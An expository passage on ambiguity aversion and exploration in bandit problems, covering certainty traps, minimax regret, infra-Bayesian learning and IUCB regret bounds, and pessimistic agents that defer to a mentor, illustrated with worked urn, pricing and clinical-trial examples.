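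The other standard answer does not alter the agent's beliefs but assumes that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts its own later choices and treats them as given. Its strategy is rational if it can never gain by changing only its current action. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and gives an example in which the agent gives up a plan it initially prefers. One-third of the balls in an urn are black, and the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be 5/12 or 1/4. An agent with λ = 10 bets on black or yellow in each of two rounds. For a tiny fee, it can see the colour of the first ball while betting on black. At the outset, the best plan is to pay the fee, bet on yellow in the second round if the first ball was yellow, and bet on black otherwise. The second round of this plan is worth 0.336, compared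 with 0.333 for betting on black. But once the agent has seen a yellow ball, it values a bet on yellow at only 0.321 and prefers to bet on black. Because it foresees this, it does not pay the fee.

The plan looks safer in advance because it bets on yellow only after a yellow ball appears, which seldom happens if yellow is rare. The plan's chance of winning the second round is 0.31 under one model and 0.37 under the other. After a yellow ball appears, the bet wins with probability 0.25 or 0.42, depending on the model, and an agent with λ = 10 dislikes this wider spread. An expected-utility agent would value the bet at 0.354 and carry out the plan.

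Epstein and Ji doubt that anyone should recommend a criterion that produces inconsistent plans and then advise the agent to act strategically against its future selves. Battigalli and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the agent's beliefs separate from its attitude toward ambiguity, while updating rules designed for consistency do not. If the agent could commit to its plan, this disagreement would not arise, and in this example the agent would buy the information.

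### An urn with one ambiguous colour

Battigalli and colleagues apply the smooth criterion round by round to see how long a sophisticated agent experiments. For each future round, the agent finds the known payoff it would value as much as its plan for that round. It then adds up these payoffs, multiplying each by a discount factor δ once for every round of delay. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that the problem continues after each round. De Lara (2017) explains in *Rationally Biased Learning* that, in the second case, the agent can expect δ/(1−δ) further rounds.

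In the paper's running example, black wins with a known probability of 1/3, and yellow wins with a probability of 0, 1/3 or 2/3, all equally likely. A win is worth 1, and the agent learns only whether its own bet won. With λ = 1, a first bet on yellow is worth 0.297, so trying it costs 0.037 compared with black. If the bet wins, the agent can rule out an urn without yellow balls, and from then on yellow is at least as good as black under every remaining model. If it loses, the agent can return to black. This option makes each later round worth 0.402 instead of 0.333. The trial therefore pays if

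0.069 · δ/(1−δ) > 0.037

which holds for δ above about 0.35. Battigalli and colleagues use δ = 0.39, so the agent tries yellow. A loss raises the weight on "no yellow balls" from 1/3 to 1/2. A second trial would then cost 0.140 and add only 0.034 to each later round, so the agent returns to black permanently. If yellow's true rate is 2/3, the first bet still loses one time in three, and that one loss is enough to put the agent in a certainty trap.

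At higher values of λ, the agent doesn't try yellow even once. For δ = 0.39, the cutoff is about λ = 1.2, and the table shows how patient the agent must be to try yellow at other values of λ.

| λ | Smallest δ at which trying yellow is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | any above 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| maxmin | none |

Now let δ be 0.8, so that the agent expects four further rounds, and let yellow's true rate be 2/3. An expected-utility agent bets on yellow again after losing the first bet and gives up only if it loses both, which happens one time in nine. An agent with λ = 5 gives up after a single loss, so it falls into the trap one time in three. An agent with λ = 20 never bets on yellow, so it is in the trap from the first round.

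Battigalli and colleagues prove general versions of these observations. Their convergence result requires that at least one model in the agent's belief eventually fits everything its strategy reveals. The agent's beliefs then converge with probability 1, and it eventually takes only self-confirming actions. This holds however patient the agent is, because it eventually has nothing left to learn from an action it repeats forever. The result supplies the learning process that their 2015 steady-state theorem left out.

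Three further results compare an ambiguity-averse agent with an expected-utility agent that starts from the same prior. First, at any belief where the expected-utility agent is willing to take an action whose payoff probabilities it knows, the averse agent also takes such an action. The other two results apply when only one action is ambiguous. If both agents see the same sequence of draws, the averse agent stops experimenting no later than the expected-utility agent. And whenever the averse agent ends up with the best action, so does the expected-utility agent, so aversion can lower but never raise the chance of ending up with it.

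When only one action is ambiguous, the same actions can last at every level of ambiguity aversion, because even an expected-utility agent can stay on black if it is pessimistic enough about yellow. In this urn, aversion affects how soon agents stop experimenting and how often they stop on the wrong colour, which a comparison of steady states would miss. The theorems compare only some aversion with none for patient agents, and rank any two levels of aversion only for agents that care solely about the current round.

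When several actions are ambiguous, caution can even help an agent learn. Battigalli and colleagues describe an agent that can bet aggressively, bet conservatively or not bet. The aggressive bet pays 10 or 0, with an average of 9 under a good model and 1 under a bad one. The conservative bet pays exactly 5 under the good model and exactly 4 under the bad one, and not betting pays 4.2. The agent thinks the models are equally likely and cares only about the current round. An expected-utility agent bets aggressively, since 5 is more than 4.5. An agent with λ = 1 bets conservatively and learns from the payoff which model is true. If the good model is true, it bets aggressively from the second round on. Under the same model, the expected-utility agent has a 10% chance of getting 0 in the first round. If it does, it lowers its weight on the good model to 0.1 and permanently stops betting. Including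 later runs of bad luck, it has a one in nine chance of permanently stopping under the good model.

The example works because the safer bet is also the more informative one. Battigalli and colleagues think this combination is unlikely in practice, but they offer no evidence, and a small pilot study is a familiar example of a low-risk action that provides a lot of information.

### When refusing to learn is optimal

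Researchers have reached similar results with maxmin agents. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, extends the classical Gittins index. An untested action's index is the known payoff per round that the agent would find equally attractive, given the option to quit. In the 20-patient trial, an expected-utility doctor with equal weights gives treatment B an index of 0.72, and so would run the trial unless the already tested treatment worked for more than 72% of patients. A maxmin doctor who considers only the two rates gives B an index of 0.3.

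Like Pozzi, Li varies how much ambiguity the agent perceives, not how averse the agent is to it. In Li's model, an agent has less reason to try an action when that action is more ambiguous, and more reason when the other actions are more ambiguous. If the doctor came to doubt A's long record, the doctor would have more reason to try B, even though nothing about B had changed. Conservative exploration therefore depends on having a well-tested alternative.

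An agent may also refuse to learn when learning requires no risky trial. Epstein and Ji study an agent that will bet once, either on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on a colour from an ambiguous urn. Before betting, it can watch a noisy signal whose average drift shows which colour is more common in the ambiguous urn. Watching costs c per unit of time. The agent is certain that the ambiguous urn's share of red balls is either ½ + α or ½ − α, and its prior probabilities for the first case range from (1−ε)/2 to (1+ε)/2. It uses recursive multiple priors, so its plans are consistent.

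If ε exceeds a cutoff, the agent bets on the known urn without watching the signal at all. In the paper's numerical example, with α = 1/8, c = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the cutoff is 0.0488. This is a small amount of ambiguity, since at ε = 0.05 the chance of a red majority lies between 0.475 and 0.525. The agent fears at every moment that the signal will drift back towards zero and teach it little, and it also needs stronger evidence before it will prefer the ambiguous urn. It therefore sees no value in watching briefly, and watching for longer would cost too much.

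Below the cutoff, more ambiguity makes the agent watch for longer, though the increase is tiny in the numerical example. If neither colour is actually more common, Epstein and Ji's formulas give an average watching time of about 0.607 with no ambiguity and 0.609 at ε = 0.04. Just past the cutoff, the agent doesn't watch at all. An agent that starts watching never ends up betting on the known urn, because it is certain that one colour is more common, so it treats a signal near zero as noise and keeps waiting.

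Epstein and Ji study a related problem in which a statistician must accept one of two hypotheses but can first pay for more data. They find that when the two possible errors carry equal losses, a maxmin statistician may stop sampling even if a Bayesian would continue under every prior in the set. Checking whether more data are worthwhile under each prior separately can therefore overstate how much data the maxmin agent will want.

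### Stopping too early without ambiguity aversion

An agent can stop exploring too soon without being averse to ambiguity. The economist Michael Rothschild made this point in 1974 with the example of a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. A seller who maximises expected profit may rationally try a price, do badly by chance, and never charge it again, even though it was the better price.

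Battigalli and colleagues use a version of his problem with two prices. At the low price, each customer buys with a probability of 0.9. At the high price, the probability is either 0.8 or 0, and the seller thinks these equally likely. Suppose a sale earns 4 at the low price and 5 at the high one, so that the low price earns 3.6 per customer on average and the high price earns either 4 or nothing. With δ = 0.95, which means the seller expects 19 further customers, an expected-utility seller tries the high price once. If the customer refuses, the seller's belief that the probability is 0.8 falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and another attempt would lower expected earnings. When the high price is the better one, this seller has a 20% chance of staying with the low price forever. A seller with λ = 2 never tries the high price, so ambiguity aversion raises the chance of this trap from 20% to 100%.

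De Lara derives a similar pattern for a walker who can either make a long detour or cross tall grass that may hide a snake. The walker has one prior, maximises expected discounted payoff, and learns about snakes only by crossing. The best strategy switches at most once, from crossing to taking the detour, and only after an encounter with a snake. The switch is permanent because the detour reveals nothing about snakes. A walker who has switched believes that snakes are too common for crossing to be worthwhile. If snakes are in fact rare enough that crossing is better, the walker will never discover that this belief overestimates the danger.

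An observer who saw only the switch might take the walker for an ambiguity-averse agent. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to see another choice that they would make differently.

### Paying for a report but not for a trial

Battigalli and colleagues argue that an ambiguity-averse agent in a bandit problem can get information only by taking the ambiguous action it dislikes. It may therefore explore less, even though it should value resolving the ambiguity.

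The 100-patient problem shows how the two motives diverge. Suppose the doctor can get a report of B's true success rate before the first patient arrives. The table uses the round-by-round smooth criterion with equal weights. Its last column gives the number of certain successes the doctor would give up for the report.

| λ | Value of trying B on 20 patients | Does the doctor try B? | Value of the report |
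|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 63.0 | yes | 2.0 |
| 1 | 61.5 | yes | 2.4 |
| 5 | 56.3 | yes | 3.5 |
| 20 | 49.5 | no | 3.5 |
| 50 | 47.4 | no | 1.4 |
| maxmin | 46 | no | 0 |

A doctor with λ = 20 will not run the trial, but would pay more for the report than an expected-utility doctor who does run it. The report's value rises with λ until λ reaches about 17, because the report replaces 20 ambiguous treatments that the doctor increasingly dislikes. Above that point, the doctor gives up on the trial. The alternative to the report is then using A throughout, which involves no ambiguity, and the report's value falls as λ rises. A maxmin doctor would pay nothing, because in the worst case the report only confirms A. Similarly, the alternative to learning for Epstein and Ji's agent is the known urn, and the value of the chance to learn falls steadily to zero as ambiguity grows. The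 claim that ambiguity-averse agents pay more for information therefore holds for moderate but not extreme aversion.

Anderson (2012) tested the claim in a laboratory, where participants faced six bandit problems with two actions each. For each problem, Anderson elicited their Gittins index and the amount they would pay to learn the true mean of the payoff distribution. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal and the payments significantly higher. This combination is more informative than early stopping alone, because an expected-utility agent who stops early through bad luck has no reason to overpay to learn the mean. Battigalli and colleagues note that Anderson's theory implicitly lets agents commit to a plan, but that the results also fit their own model, which does not assume commitment.

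Anderson's (2001) doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, tests the same prediction in an experiment and reports that the low indexes and high payments are not consistent with risk aversion, a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, or random errors that become rarer as they become more costly. However, one finding also counts against ambiguity aversion. Participants' errors should have changed with small changes in the mean and variance of the payoffs, but they changed only with the number of rounds. The thesis concludes that mental shortcuts probably contribute as well. *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* also favours this kind of explanation, since one of two biased strategies fits most of its participants best.

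Two other findings make it harder to attribute people's behaviour to moderate ambiguity aversion. Epstein and Ji cite a 2013 experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser in which some participants ignored chances to learn about an ambiguous urn, even though learning had no visible drawback. This fits very high aversion better than the moderate level that would explain Anderson's high payments. In *Three Essays on Experimental Economics and Applied Microeconomics*, Banovetz found a large and persistent tendency to explore too little in a bandit problem simple enough to involve no ambiguity. The design also controlled for attitudes to risk.

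## Worst-case agents that still explore

The maxmin doctor refuses to try treatment B because giving A to all 100 patients guarantees 50 successes, while trying B on 20 of them first guarantees only 46. A doctor can be just as pessimistic and still run the trial if the pessimism applies to regret instead of reward, or to only part of the uncertainty about B.

### Minimising the largest regret

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret across all models is smallest. The best policy earns 80 successes if B works for 80% of patients and 50 if B works for 30%.

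| Plan | Regret if B works for 30% | Regret if B works for 80% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for all 100 patients | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B for 20, then the better treatment | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A minimax-regret doctor therefore runs the trial. The rule also determines the trial's length, because a longer trial adds more regret if B is poor and a shorter one misleads the doctor more often. When regret from wrong conclusions is included, the 20-patient trial has a largest regret of about 4.1. The best fixed length is nine patients, with the doctor keeping B after six or more successes, which lowers the largest regret to about 2.3.

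The rule favors trying B partly for reasons unrelated to learning. For a single patient, the largest regret is 0.3 with A and 0.2 with B, so the rule picks B even though no later patient could benefit. The effect of learning is clearer if B's good rate is 60% instead of 80%. For one patient, the rule then picks A, whose largest regret is 0.1. Over 100 patients, never trying B could mean 10 fewer successes, while a 20-patient trial would mean about 5 fewer at most.

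This argument fails if trying B can lead to a trap, where the loss continues after the trial ends. The rule also gives up the guarantee of 50 successes, which matters to a doctor obliged to do no worse than the established treatment.

### Ambiguity inside each hypothesis

An agent can instead keep the maxmin rule but apply it to only part of its uncertainty. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor take this approach in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making they set out in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the problem of misspecification. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. But the real world contains the agent and can contain systems more complex than the agent, so no exact description is simple enough for the agent to use. They propose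 that the agent learn properties of the environment instead. For example, it might learn that every other bit in a sequence is 0 without modeling the remaining bits.

In this theory, a hypothesis assigns to each action a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The set contains every distribution that has the property in question. The agent judges action a under hypothesis h by the worst distribution in the set h(a):

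V(a, h) = min over P in h(a) of E_P[reward]

A worst-case agent can still be uncertain in the ordinary way about which hypothesis is true, giving each one a weight and updating the weights as evidence comes in.

Suppose B's success rate drifts from month to month for reasons nobody can model. Under a "weak" hypothesis the rate stays between 30% and 40%, and under a "strong" hypothesis it stays between 70% and 80%. With equal weights, B's worst-case value for a single patient is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5, the same as A's. Over 100 patients, the 20-patient trial guarantees 46 successes under the weak hypothesis and 70 under the strong one, assuming the trial identifies the right hypothesis. The doctor tries B because the trial's value is 58, compared with 50 for using A throughout.

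The doctor would not try B if a single hypothesis contained every rate from 30% to 80%. B would then score 0.3, and no trial could raise that score, because under this hypothesis B could do well during the trial and badly afterwards. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent for a similar case in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. One arm (action) of a bandit pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, whose probability of paying out is at least 0.4, and would do so no matter how often the first arm paid more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive.

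Ambiguity about a fixed success rate would instead shrink with each trial. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that data make a set of priors more alike, until taking the minimum over them no longer matters.

### Carrying value over from ruled-out branches

The agent also needs an update rule that lets it keep to its plans. In the earlier example with Ellsberg's urn, the maxmin agent would win if the ball was yellow and planned to bet on black if it was not. When it learned the ball was not yellow, it switched to red because ordinary updating discarded the chance of yellow.

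Infra-Bayesian updating keeps this chance as an extra number. Each member of a hypothesis becomes a pair (λμ, b), called an a-measure. Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. If f gives the return from each history, the pair assigns the plan a value of

λ · E_μ[f] + b

and the agent uses the lowest value in the set. Let L equal 1 for histories that fit a new observation and 0 for all others. The update is then

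(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · f])

In the first component, the agent keeps only the histories that remain possible. It adds to the offset the return that the plan would have earned in the histories that are no longer possible. The agent then rescales the whole set, which does not change how it ranks its options.

Let y be the number of yellow balls in the urn. When the agent hears "not yellow", the offset becomes y/90. Betting on black is worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90 = 2/3, whatever the value of y. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore keeps its plan to bet on black. Recursive multiple priors also removed the inconsistency, but did so by making the agent guard against urns it knew to be impossible.

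Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the offset with a coin game. The agent sees a fair coin and names a side. In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while naming the side shown guarantees only 0.25. But an agent that sees heads and forgets the tails branch is indifferent, because either answer could earn 0 or 1. With offsets of 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, the agent again scores "tails" at 0.5 and "heads" at 0.25.

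The rule has a drawback that Battigalli and colleagues had identified in updating rules designed for consistency. The update includes the return f, so the agent's beliefs after an observation depend partly on its preferences. Its choice also depends on payoffs that can no longer occur, whereas someone who considers only what is still possible might reasonably switch to red. The problem arises only when a set has several members. With one member per set and ordinary weights between hypotheses, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

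### Optimism between hypotheses

The doctor with the weak and strong hypotheses tried B because the two hypotheses had equal weights. If the strong hypothesis had had a low enough weight, the doctor would have stayed with A. Bandit algorithms can avoid this dependence on weights by being optimistic, which means choosing the option that does best under the most favorable hypothesis they have not yet ruled out.

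The standard example is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It takes every action once, and from then on takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = average payoff of a + 2 · √(ln N / n_a)

where N is the total number of rounds, n_a is the number of times the agent has taken a, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a success pays 1, a failure pays −1, and N is 10,000. If A has succeeded in half of 2,500 trials, it scores 0.12. If B has succeeded in 10 of 25 trials, its average is −0.2 but its score is 1.01, so the agent takes B again despite its worse record. If an optimistic score is accurate, the agent has chosen well. If it is too high, further trials reveal this and lower the score, so an action can't mislead the agent for long.

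*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, combined this optimism with credal sets. In an imprecise bandit, the true hypothesis h* is fixed but unknown. Each round, the agent chooses an action a, and nature then chooses any distribution in the credal set h*(a), possibly in response to everything that has happened so far. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward that is a known function of the action and the outcome.

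One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms respond to the doses according to known formulas, but the constants for this patient are unknown. The third depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The doctor can learn the constants while assuming the worst about the third symptom.

Kosoy's algorithm for such problems, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), keeps a confidence set C of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It looks for the hypothesis and action with the highest guaranteed reward:

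max over h in C, max over a, of V(a, h)

The agent repeats that action until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink C substantially, then removes the hypotheses that do not fit and chooses again. It is optimistic about which hypothesis holds but pessimistic about the outcomes under that hypothesis. The table shows how the doctor would score B before any trial.

| How the doctor scores B | Score | Choice for the first patient |
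|---|---|---|
| worst rate under either hypothesis | 0.3 | A |
| equal-weight average of the two worst rates | 0.5 | indifferent |
| worst rate under the better hypothesis (IUCB) | 0.7 | B |
| best rate under either hypothesis | 0.8 | B |

The pessimistic part of the rule is necessary for learning. Suppose A worked for 75% of patients. A fully optimistic doctor would choose B, hoping for 80%. If B then worked for 70%, the results would fit the strong hypothesis, so the doctor would have no reason to lower B's score and would keep getting 0.05 fewer successes per patient than with A. IUCB scores B at 0.7, so it keeps choosing A.

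### What the regret bounds guarantee

Kosoy measures performance against what the best action would guarantee if the agent knew h*. After N rounds, the regret against this maxmin value is

N · max over a of V(a, h*) − the lowest expected total reward nature can impose

This benchmark is easier to match than the best policy for nature's actual behaviour. If B works for 80% of patients every month and the strong hypothesis is true, the benchmark for B is still 0.7. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a reason for accepting the easier benchmark. In some problems with several steps, any agent's regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

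Kosoy proves that IUCB's regret against the maxmin value grows roughly as √N, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The bound depends on the number of unknown parameters and the geometry of the credal sets, but not on the number of actions, which may be infinite. Ordinary UCB has a bound of the same order in N, but that bound grows with the number of actions and requires each action's payoff distribution to stay fixed.

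Kosoy's proof requires four main assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome of an action.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- The unknown parameters enter the equations linearly.

The doctor's drifting success rates violate the second assumption, because "between 70% and 80%" is an inequality. Kosoy reports that even simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. An equation about the average reward alone either fixes that average or doesn't constrain it. With three symptoms, an equation can fix some combination of them and leave the rest open. An agent that sees only its reward can still use equations that leave some ambiguity if it treats the square or higher powers of the reward as part of the outcome. An equation can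 then link the average reward to the average of its square without fixing either.

Appel and Kosoy allow any convex sets, including the doctor's ranges. Their algorithm predicts the outcomes of each action and then chooses randomly among actions, with probabilities p that limit regret under models it can't yet tell apart. One version of the quantity they minimise is

max over M of [ V*(M) − expected reward from p − γ · information from p about M ]

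Here V*(M) is the maxmin value under model M, and the expected reward comes from the current predictions. The information term measures how far those predictions are from the outcomes M allows, and γ sets how much regret a unit of information is worth. This is a form of minimax regret with credit for learning. If the doctor predicts that B will fail but has not ruled out the strong hypothesis, choosing A has a regret of 0.2 per patient under that hypothesis and provides no information about it. B has a lower predicted reward, but trying it provides that information.

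The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits steadily if the model is true but the predictions keep contradicting it. Another bettor profits if the predictions are too optimistic about reward. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can profit steadily for long, which limits both kinds of error.

For problems that meet Kosoy's linear assumptions, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound also grows as √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound is proportional to the number of unknown parameters, while Kosoy's grows with the square of that number. They also cover tasks with several steps per episode. With T episodes of H steps, S possible states and A possible actions, regret grows roughly as √(H²S³AT). This result assumes that at least one behaviour open to nature keeps the expected total reward in an episode within a fixed limit.

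Both results allow nature to adapt to the agent, but nature must stay within the sets of at least one hypothesis in the agent's class. If B's rate fell to 10%, neither of the doctor's hypotheses would be true and the guarantee would not apply. The bounds also assume that no mistake is irreversible. A bandit has no state that a bad choice could damage, and an episodic task resets after each episode.

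Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found that an agent can achieve √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time in the special case where actions and outcomes form Euclidean balls and rewards and constraints are linear. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

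### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a bandit with a hidden danger. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The 0.7 arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000 in a risky world, but not in a safe one. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this catastrophe on each pull.

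Bayesian agents in the experiment start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and scores each arm by its value in the worse of the two kinds of world. Within each kind, it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more. It then picks the arm with the highest worst-case value, rather than using IUCB's optimistic rule. The table gives results for this agent and for "greedy" Bayesian agents, which pick the arm with the highest expected payoff.

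| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a model at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true, barely helps the agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate is still 0.645.

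The payoffs explain why the infra-Bayesian agent does badly in safe worlds. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so it is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, while the other arm is worth 0.3. Let w be the agent's probability that a given arm is the 0.7 arm. That arm's value is 0.3 + 0.4w in a safe world and 0.3 − 9.6w in a risky one. The agent uses the risky value because it is always lower, and this value falls as w rises. At first, both arms have w = 0.5 and a value of −4.5. If the agent pulls one and it pays, w rises to 0.7 for that arm and its value drops to −6.4, while the other arm's value rises to −2.6. As the agent learns which arm pays more, it therefore avoids that arm.

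In a safe world, each pull of the 0.3 arm adds 0.4 to the agent's regret, so the median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of that arm and one of the better arm. The agent is in a certainty trap because the 0.3 arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so the agent can never learn from pulling it that the danger is absent.

A greedy Bayesian agent values an arm at 0.3 + (0.4 − 10α)w, where α is its prior probability that the world is risky. It therefore fails by preferring the better-paying arm only when α is below 4%. In a world that is 99% risky, a prior of 5% would also be badly wrong, but the agent would still choose the safer arm. The comparison therefore shows an advantage over a Bayesian agent that is almost certain the danger does not exist, but not over every agent with a mistaken prior.

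Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows linearly. The linear growth depends on the benchmark. The agent loses 0.4 in almost every round compared with the best policy for a safe world, but almost nothing compared with the maxmin value, because the 0.3 arm offers the best guarantee when the world could be either safe or risky.

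An optimistic agent like IUCB could avoid the certainty trap by treating "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses. It would pull the 0.7 arm in a safe world, but in a risky world it would keep pulling that arm until a catastrophe ruled out the safe hypothesis. The agent can learn about the danger only by risking it, so no choice of where to place the ambiguity prevents both losses. Avoiding both requires information from elsewhere, such as from a mentor who already knows which arm is dangerous.

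## Pessimistic agents that ask a mentor

In the trap bandit, the agent could find out whether the higher-reward arm was dangerous only by pulling it. Many learning algorithms take such risks by design, because an agent that must end up with the best policy can't permanently give up on any alternative. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

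### Why trying everything is fatal

The theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose policy's value converges with probability 1, in every computable environment, to the highest value available from their current position. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of its expected future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent in a trap is asymptotically optimal because no other policy would do better from there. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weaker standard than low regret, since regret also includes the reward the agent lost by falling into the trap.

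Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. For any event E, they then prove the following:

With probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recurring and recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the power to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could never again reach a fatal state would have lost most of its abilities. But a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will come to harm.

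To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent has tried a risky manoeuvre nine times and given it up. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits this environment, so an agent that must be optimal in every computable environment has to make the tenth attempt. The same argument applies to every later attempt, so the agent repeats every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is below 0.005%.

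Even without the "no heaven" assumption, the result holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues knew of, including one that uses Thompson sampling. But it does not specify when the destruction would happen, so an agent might work usefully for a long time first.

The theorem does not always apply to a Bayesian agent that simply maximises expected reward because, like Rothschild's seller, the agent may stop exploring after a bad result. In one of the paper's examples, it permanently stops taking an action after a failure in round 100, even though the action might start producing rewards later.

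*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show that refusing to explore offers no general guarantee either. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 every round, while taking action b even once reduces all later rewards to 0. In the second, the actions swap roles. If an agent chooses action a first with probability p, it loses almost everything with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least about half of the possible reward on average. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss in both environments without information from outside its own trials.

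### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A mentor can supply that information. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that maximises expected reward when it acts alone and explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from watching, as measured by the expected KL divergence between its beliefs after and before a period of mentoring. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of asking falls to zero, and its policy's value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's.

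Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps. The experiment does not show how Mentee would perform with a mentor who makes mistakes about where the traps are.

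Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is safe, but its other actions may not be. It could generalise wrongly from what it has seen, expect a high reward from an untested action and destroy itself by taking that action. To guard against this, the agent must also be cautious when it chooses its own actions.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add that caution by judging policies by their worst case. Their agent has a set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards from the whole history and the next action, and a set of mentor-models, which predict what the mentor would do. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

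1. It updates the weights of the world-models by Bayes' rule and ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds a fixed share β.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among the models it kept. This value is Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world.
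5. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows the policy from step 3.

The first three steps apply maxmin to a set of models that shrinks or grows with the evidence. A higher β keeps more models in the set, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

The doctor's choice shows how much β can matter. Suppose treatment B may be good, fair or fatal to the clinic. Under the "fatal" model, using B once closes the clinic, and every reward after that is 0. An ordinary failure gives a reward slightly above 0, so the doctor can tell it from a closure, but the difference is small enough to ignore in the values below.

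| Model | Weight | Value of always using A | Value of always using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| fair | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| fatal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the doctor keeps the good and fair models, which have a total weight of 0.9. B's worst-case value is 0.6, so the doctor uses B. With β = 0.95, the doctor has to keep all three models. B's worst-case value is now 0, so the doctor uses A.

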